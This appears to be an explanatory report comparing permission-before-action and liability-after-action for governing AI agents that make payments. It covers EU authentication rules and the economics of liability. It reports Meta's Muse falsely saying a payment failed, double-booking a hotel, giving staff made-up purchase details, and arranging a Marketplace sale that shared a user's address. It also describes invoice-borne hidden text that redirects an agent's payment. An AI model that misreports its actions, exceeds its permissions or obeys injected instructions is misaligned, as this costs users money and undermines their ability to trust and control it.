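# Authorization Beforehand or Liability Afterwards: Two Ways to Govern Autonomous Agents

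## Permission before an action and liability after it

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions for a person or firm. Agents now answer email, book travel and buy things, and they sometimes make mistakes, such as ordering the same item twice or paying a fraudster who has planted instructions where the agent will read them. Lawmakers and companies can govern agents in two basic ways. They can require permission before an agent acts, or they can let it act and set rules for who pays when it causes a loss. Payments allow a large real-world comparison of the two, because the European Union relies more on permission and the United States relies more on liability.

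In November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents, called Dots, pay for purchases. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'* (Constantin, 2026) describes how a purchase works. The user adds a card once. If an agent then finds a pair of headphones, the user must review the items, the total and the card, and approve with a check such as a face or fingerprint scan, before the agent can buy them. The approval leaves a record of what the user allowed. The card network then issues a payment token, which stands in for the card and has its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the agent sees the real card details.

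Even if the user approves this purchase, their bank could decline it, or the shop could refuse to sell to agents at all. Amazon stops them from buying on its platform, Constantin reports, and United Airlines has said it will block them from booking tickets. If the headphones never arrive, or are the wrong ones, the loss could fall on the user, the shop, a bank or OpenAI, and there is no agreement yet on who should bear it. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what its rival agent, Muse, does. A New York enforcement attorney took nearly the opposite view at a banking conference the same month, arguing that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (PYMNTS, 2026).

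*Ex ante authorization* allows an action only after a required check or permission. *Ex post loss-bearing* lets the action go ahead and fixes who pays if it causes a loss. Under ex ante authorization, every purchase must go through the check, including the great majority that would have gone well without one. Ex post loss-bearing does not itself stop any purchase. It relies on the party who would have to pay to take care beforehand and to have the money to cover the loss.

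Real systems fall somewhere between relying only on permission before an action and relying only on liability after it. Drivers need a licence and also pay for the damage they do. The EU requires strong customer authentication (SCA), which verifies a payer using two independent elements drawn from something the payer knows, has or is, but it exempts many low-risk payments and has refund rules for the fraud that still occurs. US law makes firms bear most losses from card fraud, so they build their own checks.

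So a check before an action can exist under either regime. No US payment law requires OpenAI to ask for a face scan before each purchase. OpenAI chose to add the check, and *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) advertises it alongside the card's existing protections for eligible disputes. A company can drop a voluntary check that costs more than it saves, but not one that the law requires.

### An online card payment, step by step

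An ordinary online card payment involves a payer, a merchant and three other parties. The issuer is the payer's card provider, usually a bank, and the acquirer is the merchant's card provider. A card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and sets the rules they must follow. Suppose the payer is buying a pair of shoes for €80.

1. The payer gives the merchant a card number, expiry date and security code, or a token that replaces them. The merchant passes these to its acquirer.
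2. The issuer may now check who is paying. This is *authentication*. The card networks have a protocol for it, 3-D Secure, through which the issuer receives details of the purchase and of the device in use. The issuer either recognises the payer from those details or asks for something more, such as a fingerprint in the banking app. EU law requires authentication unless an exemption applies. US merchants mostly decide for themselves whether to use 3-D Secure.
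3. The acquirer sends a request through the network for the issuer to approve the payment. The issuer confirms that the card is valid and that the payer has enough money or credit, scores the payment for fraud risk, and answers yes or no, normally within seconds. The card industry calls this step *authorization*. A yes reserves the €80 but moves no money.
4. Once the merchant ships the shoes, it claims the money. The network works out what issuers and acquirers owe one another, the issuer pays the acquirer, and the acquirer pays the merchant, less fees. This is *settlement*, and it usually takes a day or more.
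5. The payer later sees the charge and may *dispute* it. If the complaint fits the network's rules, the issuer can reverse the payment, which is a chargeback: the €80 comes back from the acquirer, and the acquirer recovers it from the merchant. The merchant can fight the chargeback with evidence, such as proof of delivery. The time limit for starting one is commonly about four months.

Prior checks take place in the few seconds before the issuer approves or declines a payment, and losses are allocated in the months after settlement. Card network rules also make that allocation depend on the checks. A merchant that sends a payment through 3-D Secure can usually pass the loss from later fraud to the issuer, so it has a reason to authenticate even in a country where no law requires it.

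Agents use this same system. Meta's AI Muse pays through Link, a digital wallet run by the payment company Stripe, and Link can generate a virtual card for shops that do not support Link, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripeのデジタルウォレット「Link」、MetaのAI「Muse」の代理決済に対応* (2026). The merchant needs no new system to take the order, but the payer may be involved less often. A person shopping online types in the card details, authenticates the payment if the issuer asks, and perhaps reads the statement later. An agent can enter the card details instead. If it also has a broad permission given weeks earlier, the payer may first learn of the purchase from the statement.

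### Authentication, authorization and intent

When a payment goes wrong, people tend to ask whether it was "authorized", which has at least two meanings. In the card industry, it means that the issuer approved the payment. In the sense that usually decides who must refund whom, it means that the account holder agreed to the payment. If a thief uses a stolen card number and the issuer approves the purchase, the payment is authorized only in the first sense.

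Authentication concerns whether the person paying is the account holder, authorization (in the sense of consent) whether the account holder agreed to this payment, and intent whether the payment was what the account holder wanted. A payment by a thief with a stolen card fails on all three counts. When a fraudster talks someone into paying for a holiday flat that does not exist, the payer is the real account holder and agreed to pay, so only intent is missing. This kind of fraud is usually called payer manipulation.

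SCA handles authentication fairly well. It also partly establishes consent, because the rules for online payments tie the check to a particular amount and payee, so the payer has at least confirmed those. It doesn't verify that the flat exists. *Agentic Payments* (2026), by the law firm Osborne Clarke, summarises European reports that fraudsters increasingly manipulate users into starting payments instead of attacking the authentication process.

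When people shop for themselves, their intent rarely needs separate treatment outside fraud cases, because the person who wants an item also chooses and buys it. When an agent chooses and buys for someone, an honest mistake can make the purchase differ from what that person wanted. Le Fil IA's *L'agent Muse de Meta a failli me coûter 414 dollars* (2026), a French summary of a story in The Information, describes a journalist who had Meta's agent Muse book two nights at a Marriott hotel in California. Muse reported that the payment had failed and the card had not been charged, but the payment had gone through. It also booked the same stay twice, and hotel staff had to cancel one booking to spare the journalist a further $408 plus taxes and fees. Stricter proof of identity would not have caught the error, because the card belonged to the journalist, who had provided it to book a hotel.

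Consent is also harder to establish when an agent makes a deal than when a human shopper pays at a checkout. In September 2026, a Facebook user found that Muse had negotiated a sale on Marketplace, the site's classified ads section, shared the user's address with the buyer and arranged a pickup, without the user realising that someone was coming. When Sood (2026) reported the case in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, Meta was still investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had overstepped its permissions or acted on permission it already had.

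The same uncertainty can determine who loses money. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, imagines a very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden text with new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. UK law lets a payer consent in advance instead of approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the business authorized this one. The business can answer that it agreed to pay its suppliers, not whoever an invoice named. RUSI points out that the rules do not make clear whether a customer who sets up an agent is permitting it only to pay known suppliers at verified bank details or giving it the much broader permission to choose who gets paid.

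Part of the difficulty is proving what the user authorized. According to PYMNTS, a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. Card payment messages include the amount and the merchant's name, but not instructions such as "refundable rooms only". Osborne Clarke expects disputes to depend on whether the user agreed to the particular payee, amount and timing, and on whether anyone can prove it. The firm recommends authenticating the agent as well as the user, and checking each action against a mandate, which is a recorded statement of what the agent may do, for whom and within what limits.

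Requiring users to approve each purchase, as ChatGPT Wallet does, brings what they consent to closer to what they intend, since they see the basket before paying. But this safeguard depends on the accuracy of the information on the screen. Internal Meta posts that Paul reviewed describe Muse giving staff made-up information about purchases. Meta called the problems in those posts isolated incidents. A user who approves a purchase because of an invented detail has passed the identity check and agreed to the payment, but still does not get what they wanted.

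### Measuring fraud

Regulators and card companies usually state fraud rates in basis points. One basis point is one hundredth of one percent, or €1 in every €10,000. If a bank's customers spend €40 million online in a year and €20,000 of that is fraud, the rate is 20,000 ÷ 40,000,000 = 0.0005, which is 0.05 percent, or 5 basis points.

A fraud rate counts only fraud. It would not include the double hotel booking, or a sale that a merchant lost because the buyer gave up at the authentication screen. Fraud rates are therefore good evidence of whether a regime keeps thieves out but very weak evidence of whether an agent buys the right thing. As agents take over more purchases, the fraud rate could fall while the number of unwanted payments grows.

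Card payments are one of the best fields for comparing permission with liability. People make billions of them, so even a difference of a basis point or two is detectable. Losses are measured in money, and banks and regulators already collect the figures. Most importantly, two very large economies with similar card networks chose different approaches. The economies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is not a controlled experiment, and payments are easier to reverse than many other actions an agent might take.

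### Agents already in consumer use

Meta released Muse in the United States and Canada on September 8, 2026. By October 21, more than 10 million people there had set it up, according to figures from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026). A quarter of them used it daily. Shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200. In the first week, Meta had to work with Stripe to raise credit limits because volumes exceeded both companies' expectations. Muse reached the UK in late November. Each purchase there needs its own approval, even when the shopper has already connected the store and saved a payment method, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026).

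OpenAI has moved more slowly on payments. It launched Dots in September for Pro subscribers, then Wallet on November 13 for Pro users in the US. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that on December 2 OpenAI opened Dots to the cheaper Plus plan and extended Wallet to Plus users in the US. The same day, OpenAI began offering Dots in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, after a delay it attributed to regulatory approvals.

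AI shopping tools have many users, but agents so far place only a tiny share of orders. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that more than half of Black Friday shoppers in 2026 used AI to help them choose, but agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Muse accounted for 53 percent of agent orders, according to data from the fraud-prevention firm Forter cited in Agile Brand Guide's *Yesterday's Marketing Technology & AI News* (2026). At this volume, losses from agents' purchases would hardly show up yet in any national fraud statistic, and almost all the evidence on permission beforehand and liability afterwards comes from payments that people made themselves.

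For now, both companies stop and ask the user about each purchase. Constantin reports that OpenAI expects people, over time, to hand purchases to their agents entirely, within limits they set on spending, categories or time periods.

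## The economics of choosing between prior rules and later liability

Economists have compared prior rules with later liability since the 1970s, mostly for accidents such as car crashes, pollution and injuries from products. Their standard model, as Shavell (2005) sets it out in *Liability for Accidents*, starts with one party whose activity may harm others. That party spends an amount x on care, such as better brakes, staff training or fraud checks. More care lowers p(x), the probability of harm, though each extra euro lowers it by less than the one before. If harm occurs, it costs h. The expected cost to everyone together is

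x + p(x)h

and the efficient level of care is the x that makes this sum smallest. At that point, one more euro of care would prevent exactly one euro of expected harm. Some harm usually remains, because preventing it would cost more than it saves.

Suppose a company runs a shopping agent that might send €1,000 of a customer's money to a fraudster. The company decides how much to spend on checks for that customer.

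| Spending on care | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 10% | €100 | €100 |
| €10 | 5% | €50 | €60 |
| €20 | 3% | €30 | €50 |
| €30 | 2.5% | €25 | €55 |

The efficient choice is €20. Going up to €30 costs another €10 and prevents only €5 of expected loss.

Now suppose the law makes the company repay the full €1,000 whenever the loss happens, which lawyers call strict liability. The company's expected cost then equals the total cost in the table, so it spends €20 out of self-interest. A court only has to measure the harm, and no official has to work out the right amount of care.

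Under the more common negligence rule, the company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. If the court sets the standard at €20, a company that spends €20 owes nothing more, while one that spends €10 faces a total expected cost of €60. The company therefore again chooses to spend €20. But the court now has to know the right level of care and find out what the company did.

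The two rules also affect how much of the activity takes place. Under strict liability, each customer costs the company €50, so it serves only customers who bring in more than that. Under negligence, each costs it €20, so it will serve a customer worth €30 even though doing so costs society €50. Shavell shows more generally that negligence can produce the right level of care and still allow too much of the activity. The difference could matter for agents that act thousands of times a day, because a small expected loss on each action adds up even when the developer has been careful.

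### When liability weakens

All of this assumes that the injurer can pay and that someone makes it pay. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, drops both assumptions. If the company's assets are y and the chance that the victim sues is q, the company minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the company's assets. With the same shopping agent, the company's expected costs become:

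| Spending on care | Full liability | Company has only €400 | Company has only €400 and faces a 40% chance of suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €100 | €40 | €16 |
| €10 | €60 | €30 | €18 |
| €20 | €50 | €32 | €24.80 |
| €30 | €55 | €40 | €34 |

A company with only €400 to lose spends €10 on care instead of €20. A rich company with only a 40 percent chance of being sued makes the same choice, since 40 percent of €1,000 is also €400. If a company has only €400 to lose and only a 40 percent chance of being sued, its cheapest option is to spend nothing on care, and the expected loss rises to €100.

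Courts can correct for a low chance of suit by raising damages to h/q, which here is €2,500. The company then expects to pay €1,000 per loss, as it would under full liability. Higher damages have no effect on a company with only €400, which cannot pay even the original €1,000. Lawmakers can instead require liability insurance, but Shavell's 2005 survey finds that this improves care only if insurers can see what precautions a company takes and set premiums accordingly. Otherwise, the insured company has even less reason to be careful. Lawmakers can also hold a richer party liable for a poorer one it can control, as the law does with employers and their employees.

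Legal scholars disagree about how much such repairs can fix. Galle, in *In Praise of Ex Ante Regulation*, argues that the usual preference for acting after the fact overlooks large social costs, especially when firms with limited liability cause the harm. A reply, *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016), defends later liability, with a role for mandatory insurance.

The chance of having to pay can be very low in practice. In the introduction to *Regulation vs. Litigation*, Kessler (2010) reports a study of 30,000 patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Only one in fifteen of those injured by negligence received compensation, and five-sixths of the compensated cases showed no evidence of negligence. Kessler also cites a 1991 review by Huber and Litan, covering industries such as aviation, chemicals and carmaking, which found only weak evidence that liability had made products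 safer, and that regulation and bad publicity seemed to matter more.

### What prior rules need to know

A prior rule avoids these problems because a company must take the required care before it operates, even if it owns little or is unlikely to be sued. But the right rule is hard to choose. In a 1983 paper, Shavell considers a group of parties who would each cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm in an accident. Each party knows its own figure, but the regulator knows only the range and has to set one standard for all. Ideal spending on care runs from about $69 for the least dangerous party to about $92 for the most dangerous. The best single standard is $86.12, which is right for a party that would cause $55,000 of harm, too strict for those that would cause less, and too lax for those that would cause more.

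Liability does better than this standard if every party has $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, or if each has $70,000 and a 65 percent chance. The standard does better if each has $60,000 and a 50 percent chance. Moderate weaknesses in liability are therefore not enough to justify a prior rule, because the rule's own errors may be worse.

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four determinants of the choice:

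- **Knowledge of the risk.** Liability leaves decisions about care to the parties, so it works well when they know more than the regulator does. Someone felling a tree in their own garden knows more about the danger to the neighbour's garage than any agency could. With pollutants or medicines, a regulator may know more than the firms or the public.
- **Ability to pay.** Prior rules become more attractive as the possible harm grows relative to the injurer's assets.
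- **Escape from suit.** Victims may not notice the harm or be able to trace its source, or each may lose too little to bother suing.
- **Administrative cost.** A liability system has work to do only when something goes wrong, whereas a prior check costs something every time.

If five payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, approving every payment beforehand requires 10,000 checks, while assigning liability afterwards leads to at most five disputes over fraud. But a dispute can cost far more than a check, so comparing the numbers of each is not enough. Checks can also drive away legitimate buyers.

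Kessler credits a 1977 article by Donald Wittman with the related point that authorities can monitor either inputs (the precautions people take) or outputs (the injuries that follow). Liability becomes less attractive when tracing injuries and assigning responsibility for them costs more than inspecting precautions. It is easy to see whether a factory has a chimney of the required height, but hard to prove that its smoke caused a particular person's illness. With a shopping agent, it is easy to check a log for whether the user approved a purchase. Deciding whether the agent booked the wrong hotel room may require evidence of what the user asked for and what the agent saw.

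### Using both at once

In Shavell's 1983 model, it is generally best to combine a prior rule with liability, and to make the rule looser than it would be on its own. If each party has $80,000 and a 90 percent chance of being sued, adding liability lowers the best minimum standard from $86.12 to $70. That standard affects only parties that would cause less than about $13,000 of harm, because the threat of liability makes the others spend more than the minimum. If each party has $60,000 and a 50 percent chance of being sued, liability is too weak to justify a looser rule, so the best standard stays at $86.12 and adding liability changes nothing.

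That argument holds only if some injurers are unable to pay or are never sued. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson, 1990) gives a different reason for combining prior rules with later liability, which applies even when firms can pay and victims always sue. Under a negligence rule, a firm may not know how much care a court will later require.

In the shopping agent example, suppose a court has a two-thirds chance of requiring no spending on care and a one-third chance of requiring €60. The average requirement is €20, which is the efficient amount. But a company that spends less than €60 expects to pay for only a third of the losses it causes. Including this expected liability, its total cost is €26.67 if it spends €10 on care and €30 if it spends €20, so it chooses €10. Now suppose a law requires at least €10. If the company concludes that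 courts will no longer accept a standard of zero, it expects them to require €60 and to make it pay for every loss if it spends less. Its best choice is then €20. The law thus raises the company's spending to the efficient amount, even though it requires only half that amount and the company was already complying.

The result depends on how firms expect courts to respond to the new rule, and it can be reversed. The 1987 working paper by Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen shows that when firms are only slightly unsure of the legal standard, they tend to take too much care, because a little extra spending greatly reduces the chance of being found negligent. A minimum rule then increases the excess. The paper cites genetic engineering, then new, as a case of great uncertainty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment also titled *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, treat the 1990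 result as a conjecture and add a premise needed to complete it.

Evidence on combining prior approval with later liability is mixed. In 1988, the United States sharply reduced the liability of vaccine makers but still required official approval before sale. Philipson, Sun and Goldman, whose study Kessler summarises, found that vaccine prices fell and safety did not change. In that market, liability seems to have raised prices without improving safety, perhaps because vaccine makers already had to take enough care to win approval.

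Another study in Kessler's volume, by John Coates, compares a prior rule with later review in company takeovers. A target company sometimes promises a bidder a "break fee", payable if another bidder wins. Britain caps these fees in advance, while American courts review them afterwards. Across 2,579 bids between 1989 and 2008, Britain had lower fees and more deals that attracted rival bidders, but fewer completed bids. Coates does not conclude that either country was better off. The British cap may have restrained the behaviour it targeted but also prevented some deals. Payment regulators face the same trade-off.

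### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply

So far, one party has controlled the risk. In a payment, several parties do, and the law has to choose which of them bears the loss. An influential answer, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, is to put it on the *least-cost avoider*, the party that can prevent the loss most cheaply. If a bank could prevent a €1,000 fraud for €20 and the customer could prevent it for €60, the bank should bear the loss. If the customer bore it instead, they would either spend €40 more than the bank would have or, if they did not realise the danger, fail to prevent the fraud.

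The starting rule matters a great deal because individual customers do not negotiate over a bank's security software. If they did, they could pay the bank to take the precaution, and the rule would matter less.

Shavell's 2005 survey notes that the idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Often both need to take some care. For example, a bank has to protect its machines and its customers have to protect their PINs. If the bank refunds every loss, customers have less reason to be careful, so the law may deny or reduce a refund when the customer was careless. The outcome of a dispute can then depend on who has to prove what the customer did.

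### Disputed cash withdrawals in the United States and Britain

Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher at Cambridge University, reports in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993) that the US and Britain placed the burden of proof differently in disputes over cash-machine withdrawals. US banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove fraud by the customer. He writes that British regulators and courts demanded less of banks, which told customers who complained of "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken the money.

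The bank was usually the least-cost avoider in the cases Anderson collected. It issued the cards and PINs, ran the machines and employed some of the thieves. In Hastings, a bank clerk issued an extra card on a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200 each. The bank did not believe the customer's complaint, and the theft was discovered only because the clerk confessed. At another bank, managers dropped a procedure that required two employees to control cards and PINs, and losses rose tenfold.

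Anderson argues that the British approach also kept banks from learning about their own failures. Thefts by staff tended to show up at machines near the victim's home, which banks took as a sign of customer carelessness. More thefts by employees therefore made banks more confident that their systems were sound. In the United States, by contrast, the duty to refund helped promote encryption and video surveillance, according to Anderson. It also led to some false claims, which cost the average US bank an estimated $15,000 a year.

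This is useful evidence that a burden of proof can affect a bank's behaviour, but weak evidence of how much fraud it prevents. Anderson was advising the plaintiffs in a large British lawsuit against banks, and gathered material from former bank employees, criminals, victims' statements and published sources. Cases found this way are likely to include the banks' worst failures. The paper gives no comparable fraud rates for the two countries, and some of its details complicate the contrast between them. A New York bank had lost more than $80,000 in a theft that used account numbers printed on discarded receipts, a weakness that later appeared in Britain too. Italy had worse card forgery than Britain, with losses of almost 0.5 percent of cash-machine turnover. Anderson attributes this to fake machines and to real ones that could not check withdrawals with the bank immediately.

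British practice also changed. Anderson records in *Claims Involving Electronic Payment Systems* that banks limited customers' liability for disputed cash-machine withdrawals to £50. A House of Lords committee later wanted the law to make banks liable for all cash-machine and online-banking losses, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by Cambridge security researchers. British banks had been liable since 1882 for honouring forged cheques.

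Anderson argues in *Liability and Computer Security* that many security systems are at least as much about shedding liability as about reducing risk. A bank that can point to a correct PIN may use it as proof that the customer made or allowed the withdrawal, even if an employee stole the PIN. Prior authorization for agents carries the same danger. A record that the user approved a purchase can help prevent mistakes, but a company can also use it to make the user pay for them.

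### The four determinants applied to an AI agent

Each party to an agent's purchase knows something different about the risk. The user knows what they wanted, although they may not have told the agent everything. The developer can study errors across many users, the bank can compare a payment with millions of others, and the merchant knows whether the goods match their description. The choice between prior rules and later liability depends partly on which party can prevent a given mistake most cheaply, and on whether a regulator knows enough to tell that party how.

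The parties' ability to pay varies just as much. An agent's developer may be a company as large as Meta or a start-up with little money, and a dishonest merchant may disappear before the goods are due. If the contract leaves the loss with the user, the user may be unable to absorb it, and the developer may have too little reason to fix the agent. Whether developers have enough assets to pay also matters for proposals to make them liable for other kinds of harm caused by AI.

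Some losses may also go unclaimed, because a user has to notice a wrong purchase, think it worth disputing and show what caused it. The cause might be a vague instruction, a fault in the agent or hidden text on the merchant's page. It also matters whether the user has to prove that the agent went beyond its instructions, or the developer or the bank has to prove that it did not.

Administrative cost depends on how often agents make mistakes, how much of the user's time each approval takes, how many bad purchases approvals prevent, and how much the bank and merchant spend on each remaining dispute.

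## How the EU's authentication rule and its exemptions work

The EU requires a check before most electronic payments, but lets payment providers skip it when the risk looks low. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), better known as PSD2, sets the basic requirement and determines who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) supplies the technical detail and has applied since September 14, 2019.

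PSD2 requires SCA when a payer looks at an account online, starts an electronic payment, or takes any other remote action that creates a risk of fraud. Banks and other payment providers, not shops, must apply it, although a shop that doesn't accept SCA can end up paying for the fraud. If only one of the two providers in a payment is in the EU, the rules cover only the part of the payment that takes place there.

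### Two elements and a code

SCA uses at least two elements, which can be of three kinds. *Knowledge* is something only the user knows, such as a PIN. *Possession* is something only the user has, such as a phone. *Inherence* is something the user is, which a fingerprint or face scan can confirm. The elements must be independent, which means that breaking one does not make another less reliable. If a bank let anyone holding a customer's phone reset the PIN, the PIN would add almost no protection against a thief who had the phone.

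Phones make independence harder, because the banking app and the fingerprint reader are on the same device. The Commission's regulation allows this but requires the bank to keep the sensitive software in a separate secure environment, detect whether anyone has altered the phone or the app, and limit the damage if someone has.

When the elements are correct, the system generates an authentication code, which the bank accepts only once. Nobody should be able to forge the code or work out a new one from an old one. If an attempt fails, the system must not reveal which element was wrong, since that would let a thief guess them one at a time. The bank must block the user, at least temporarily, after no more than five failures in a row.

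For remote payments, the code must also be tied to a specific amount and payee, which is called *dynamic linking*. If someone is buying shoes for €80, the bank must tell the payer the amount and the shop, and the code works only for that combination. If malware then changes the amount to €800 or replaces the shop with a fraudster, the code becomes invalid and the payment fails. Without dynamic linking, a thief who intercepted a code could use it for a different purchase.

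When nobody knows the final amount in advance, as when a hotel reserves money for possible extras, the payer agrees to a sum that the bank may block on the card, and the code is linked to that sum. A payer can also approve a batch of payments at once, with a code linked to the total and to the named payees. The law does not require the code to be linked to what the payer is buying, so a payment for the wrong size of shoe can still be authenticated.

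### The exemptions

The Commission's regulation allows payment providers to skip SCA in these cases:

| Exemption | Payments it covers | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Contactless | Tapping a card or phone in a shop | Up to €50 each; since the last SCA, earlier taps total no more than €150 or number no more than five |
| Low value | Remote payments | Up to €30 each; since the last SCA, earlier payments total no more than €100 or number no more than five |
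| Fares and parking | Payments at unattended terminals | No limit on the amount |
| Trusted beneficiaries | Payments to anyone on the payer's list | The payer passes SCA to create or change the list |
| Recurring payments | A series with the same amount and payee | The payer passes SCA for the first payment and for any change |
| Own accounts | Transfers between one person's accounts at one provider | No limit on the amount |
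| Secure corporate protocols | Payments through systems that only businesses can use | The authorities consider the system at least as secure as PSD2 requires |
| Transaction risk analysis (TRA) | Remote payments that the provider scores as low-risk | Up to €500, depending on the provider's fraud rate |

Exemptions are optional for the provider, so a bank that distrusts a €12 payment can still ask for a fingerprint. Providers must monitor payments for fraud whether or not they use an exemption, looking for stolen credentials, signs of malware and known scams.

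The exemptions for contactless and low-value payments limit how much a thief can take before the next check. Tapping a lost card, for example, yields a few hundred euros at most. Whether a bank limits the total amount or the number of payments matters most for very small purchases. If online payments are €4 each, a bank that uses the €100 total can allow about 25 before asking for SCA, while a bank that counts payments must ask after about five.

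The trusted-beneficiary exemption has no cap on the amount and no expiry date, so a payer who passes one check to add a shop to the list can avoid separate checks there for years. The payer's own bank keeps the list, so a shop cannot add itself. A thief who gets into the account can use the exemption only to pay people and shops already on the victim's list.

Recurring payments have a tighter limit, because the amount must stay the same. A tenant who sets up a monthly transfer of €900 for rent authenticates once, but has to authenticate again if the rent rises to €950.

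The exemption for secure corporate protocols suits a company whose accounting system sends hundreds of supplier payments a night. Employees don't have to approve each payment with a fingerprint, because the system itself provides the security.

### Transaction risk analysis as an algorithm

For most exemptions, a bank only needs to know the amount, the payee and what the payer has done before. TRA also depends on how much fraud the provider has had. The procedure works as follows:

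1. **Calculate the provider's fraud rate.** The provider adds up the value of its fraudulent remote payments over 90 days and divides it by the value of all its remote payments of the same type. It does this separately for cards and credit transfers. Fraud counts even if the provider later recovers the money.
2. **Find the highest tier the rate allows.** The regulation's annex sets a maximum fraud rate for exempting payments of up to €100, €250 and €500.
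3. **Score the payment.** The provider compares the payment with the payer's past spending, among other things, and combines the results into a risk score. It must also find none of six warning signs: abnormal spending or behaviour, unusual information about the device or software, malware, a known fraud pattern, an abnormal location for the payer, or a high-risk location for the payee.
4. **Exempt or authenticate.** If the amount is within the tier and the payment looks low-risk, the provider may skip SCA. Otherwise the payer has to authenticate, unless another exemption applies.
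5. **Withdraw the exemption after a sustained breach.** If the fraud rate rises above the maximum for a tier, the provider must tell its regulator immediately. After two consecutive quarters above the maximum, it must stop using that tier. It can return after one quarter at or below the maximum, once it has notified the regulator and supplied evidence.

The annex sets these maximum fraud rates:

| Largest payment that can skip SCA | Remote card payments | Remote credit transfers |
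|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% (13 basis points) | 0.015% (1.5 basis points) |
| €250 | 0.06% (6 basis points) | 0.01% (1 basis point) |
| €500 | 0.01% (1 basis point) | 0.005% (0.5 basis points) |

For card payments, the maximum fraud rate for the €500 tier is one-sixth of that for the €250 tier. Credit transfers have stricter limits than cards in every tier.

Suppose an acquirer handles €200 million of remote card payments each quarter. To use the €250 tier, it has to keep fraud to 6 basis points, or €120,000 a quarter.

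| Quarter | Fraud | Fraud rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €100,000 | 5 basis points | The acquirer can exempt payments up to €250 |
| Second | €140,000 | 7 basis points | It reports the breach but keeps the €250 tier |
| Third | €140,000 | 7 basis points | After a second breach in a row, its limit falls to €100 |
| Fourth | €110,000 | 5.5 basis points | It can return to €250 after notifying the regulator |

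At first, the acquirer could exempt both the €80 shoes and a €240 coat. After the third quarter, the shoes still qualify because the acquirer's fraud rate of 7 basis points is well below the 13 allowed for payments up to €100, but the buyer of the coat has to authenticate.

The regulator needs to know less under TRA than under a uniform rule, because the provider designs its own scoring formula and probably knows more about its customers than a regulator does. In Wittman's terms, SCA regulates an input, the bank's precautions, while the TRA limits regulate an output, the resulting fraud. TRA depends on accurate figures, so an auditor must review the method, the model and the fraud rates at least once a year. The auditor must come from outside the firm in the first year and at least every three years after that.

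The fraud rate covers all the provider's remote payments of that type, including those that passed SCA. A provider can therefore lower its rate by preventing fraud or by taking on safer customers. A shop with almost no fraud may be unable to benefit from TRA through its acquirer if the acquirer's other shops have a lot of fraud.

The issuer and the acquirer can each use TRA, and only the one that wants to use it needs a low enough fraud rate, according to *Criteria for the application of the transaction risk analysis (TRA) exemption*, the European Banking Authority's answer to a question about the rules. The issuer makes the final decision. If it rejects an exemption the acquirer requested, it can insist on SCA, or decline the payment if SCA is not technically possible.

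Under another EBA answer with the same title, the fraud rate includes payments that a fraudster manipulated the payer into making, even if the payer passed SCA. It excludes "friendly fraud", in which cardholders knowingly buy something and then falsely report the payment as fraud.

### Payments that the merchant starts

PSD2 requires SCA for payments that the payer starts. When an electricity company charges a customer's card each month, the company starts the payment, and the customer doesn't have to do anything. Such a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT) falls outside the SCA requirement, so it does not need an exemption.

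Card payments usually involve some action by the cardholder, so not every charge to a saved card is a merchant-initiated transaction (MIT). The EBA's *Applicability of SCA to ‘card payments initiated by the payee only’* requires that the customer has given the merchant a mandate to charge the card, under an agreement to supply goods or services, and that no specific action by the customer is needed to trigger the charge. A customer who gives the mandate online must pass SCA at that point. If a shopper with a saved card clicks "buy", the click triggers the payment, so it is not an MIT. It is harder to decide whether the customer triggered the payment when an AI agent places the order.

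The EBA's *Payee-initiated transactions with irregular period or variable amount* explains that the timing and amount of MITs can vary. A bike-sharing company can add up a month's rides and charge for them together, and a phone company can top up a prepaid balance whenever it falls below an agreed level. But a continuing agreement to buy something is not enough without a mandate to charge for it. The Commission prepared both of these answers, but they are unofficial opinions, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law definitively.

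Direct debits, in which a company collects money straight from a customer's bank account, also fall outside the requirement. Setting one up online needs SCA only if a payment provider takes part in creating the mandate, according to PayTechLaw's *EBA clarification*. A customer can give the mandate directly to a gym, for example, without passing SCA.

Merchant-initiated transactions (MITs) have no fixed cap and do not depend on the provider's fraud rate. Instead, PSD2 gives payers a right to a refund on some payments they authorized. The payer has eight weeks to claim back the full amount if the authorization did not specify an exact sum and the charge was higher than the payer could reasonably have expected. For example, a customer whose phone bill is usually €30 could dispute a charge of €400. The bank can require the payer to prove that these conditions apply, and it has ten business days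 to pay or explain its refusal. For direct debits in euros, the payer can claim a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason.

### Who pays when a provider skips SCA

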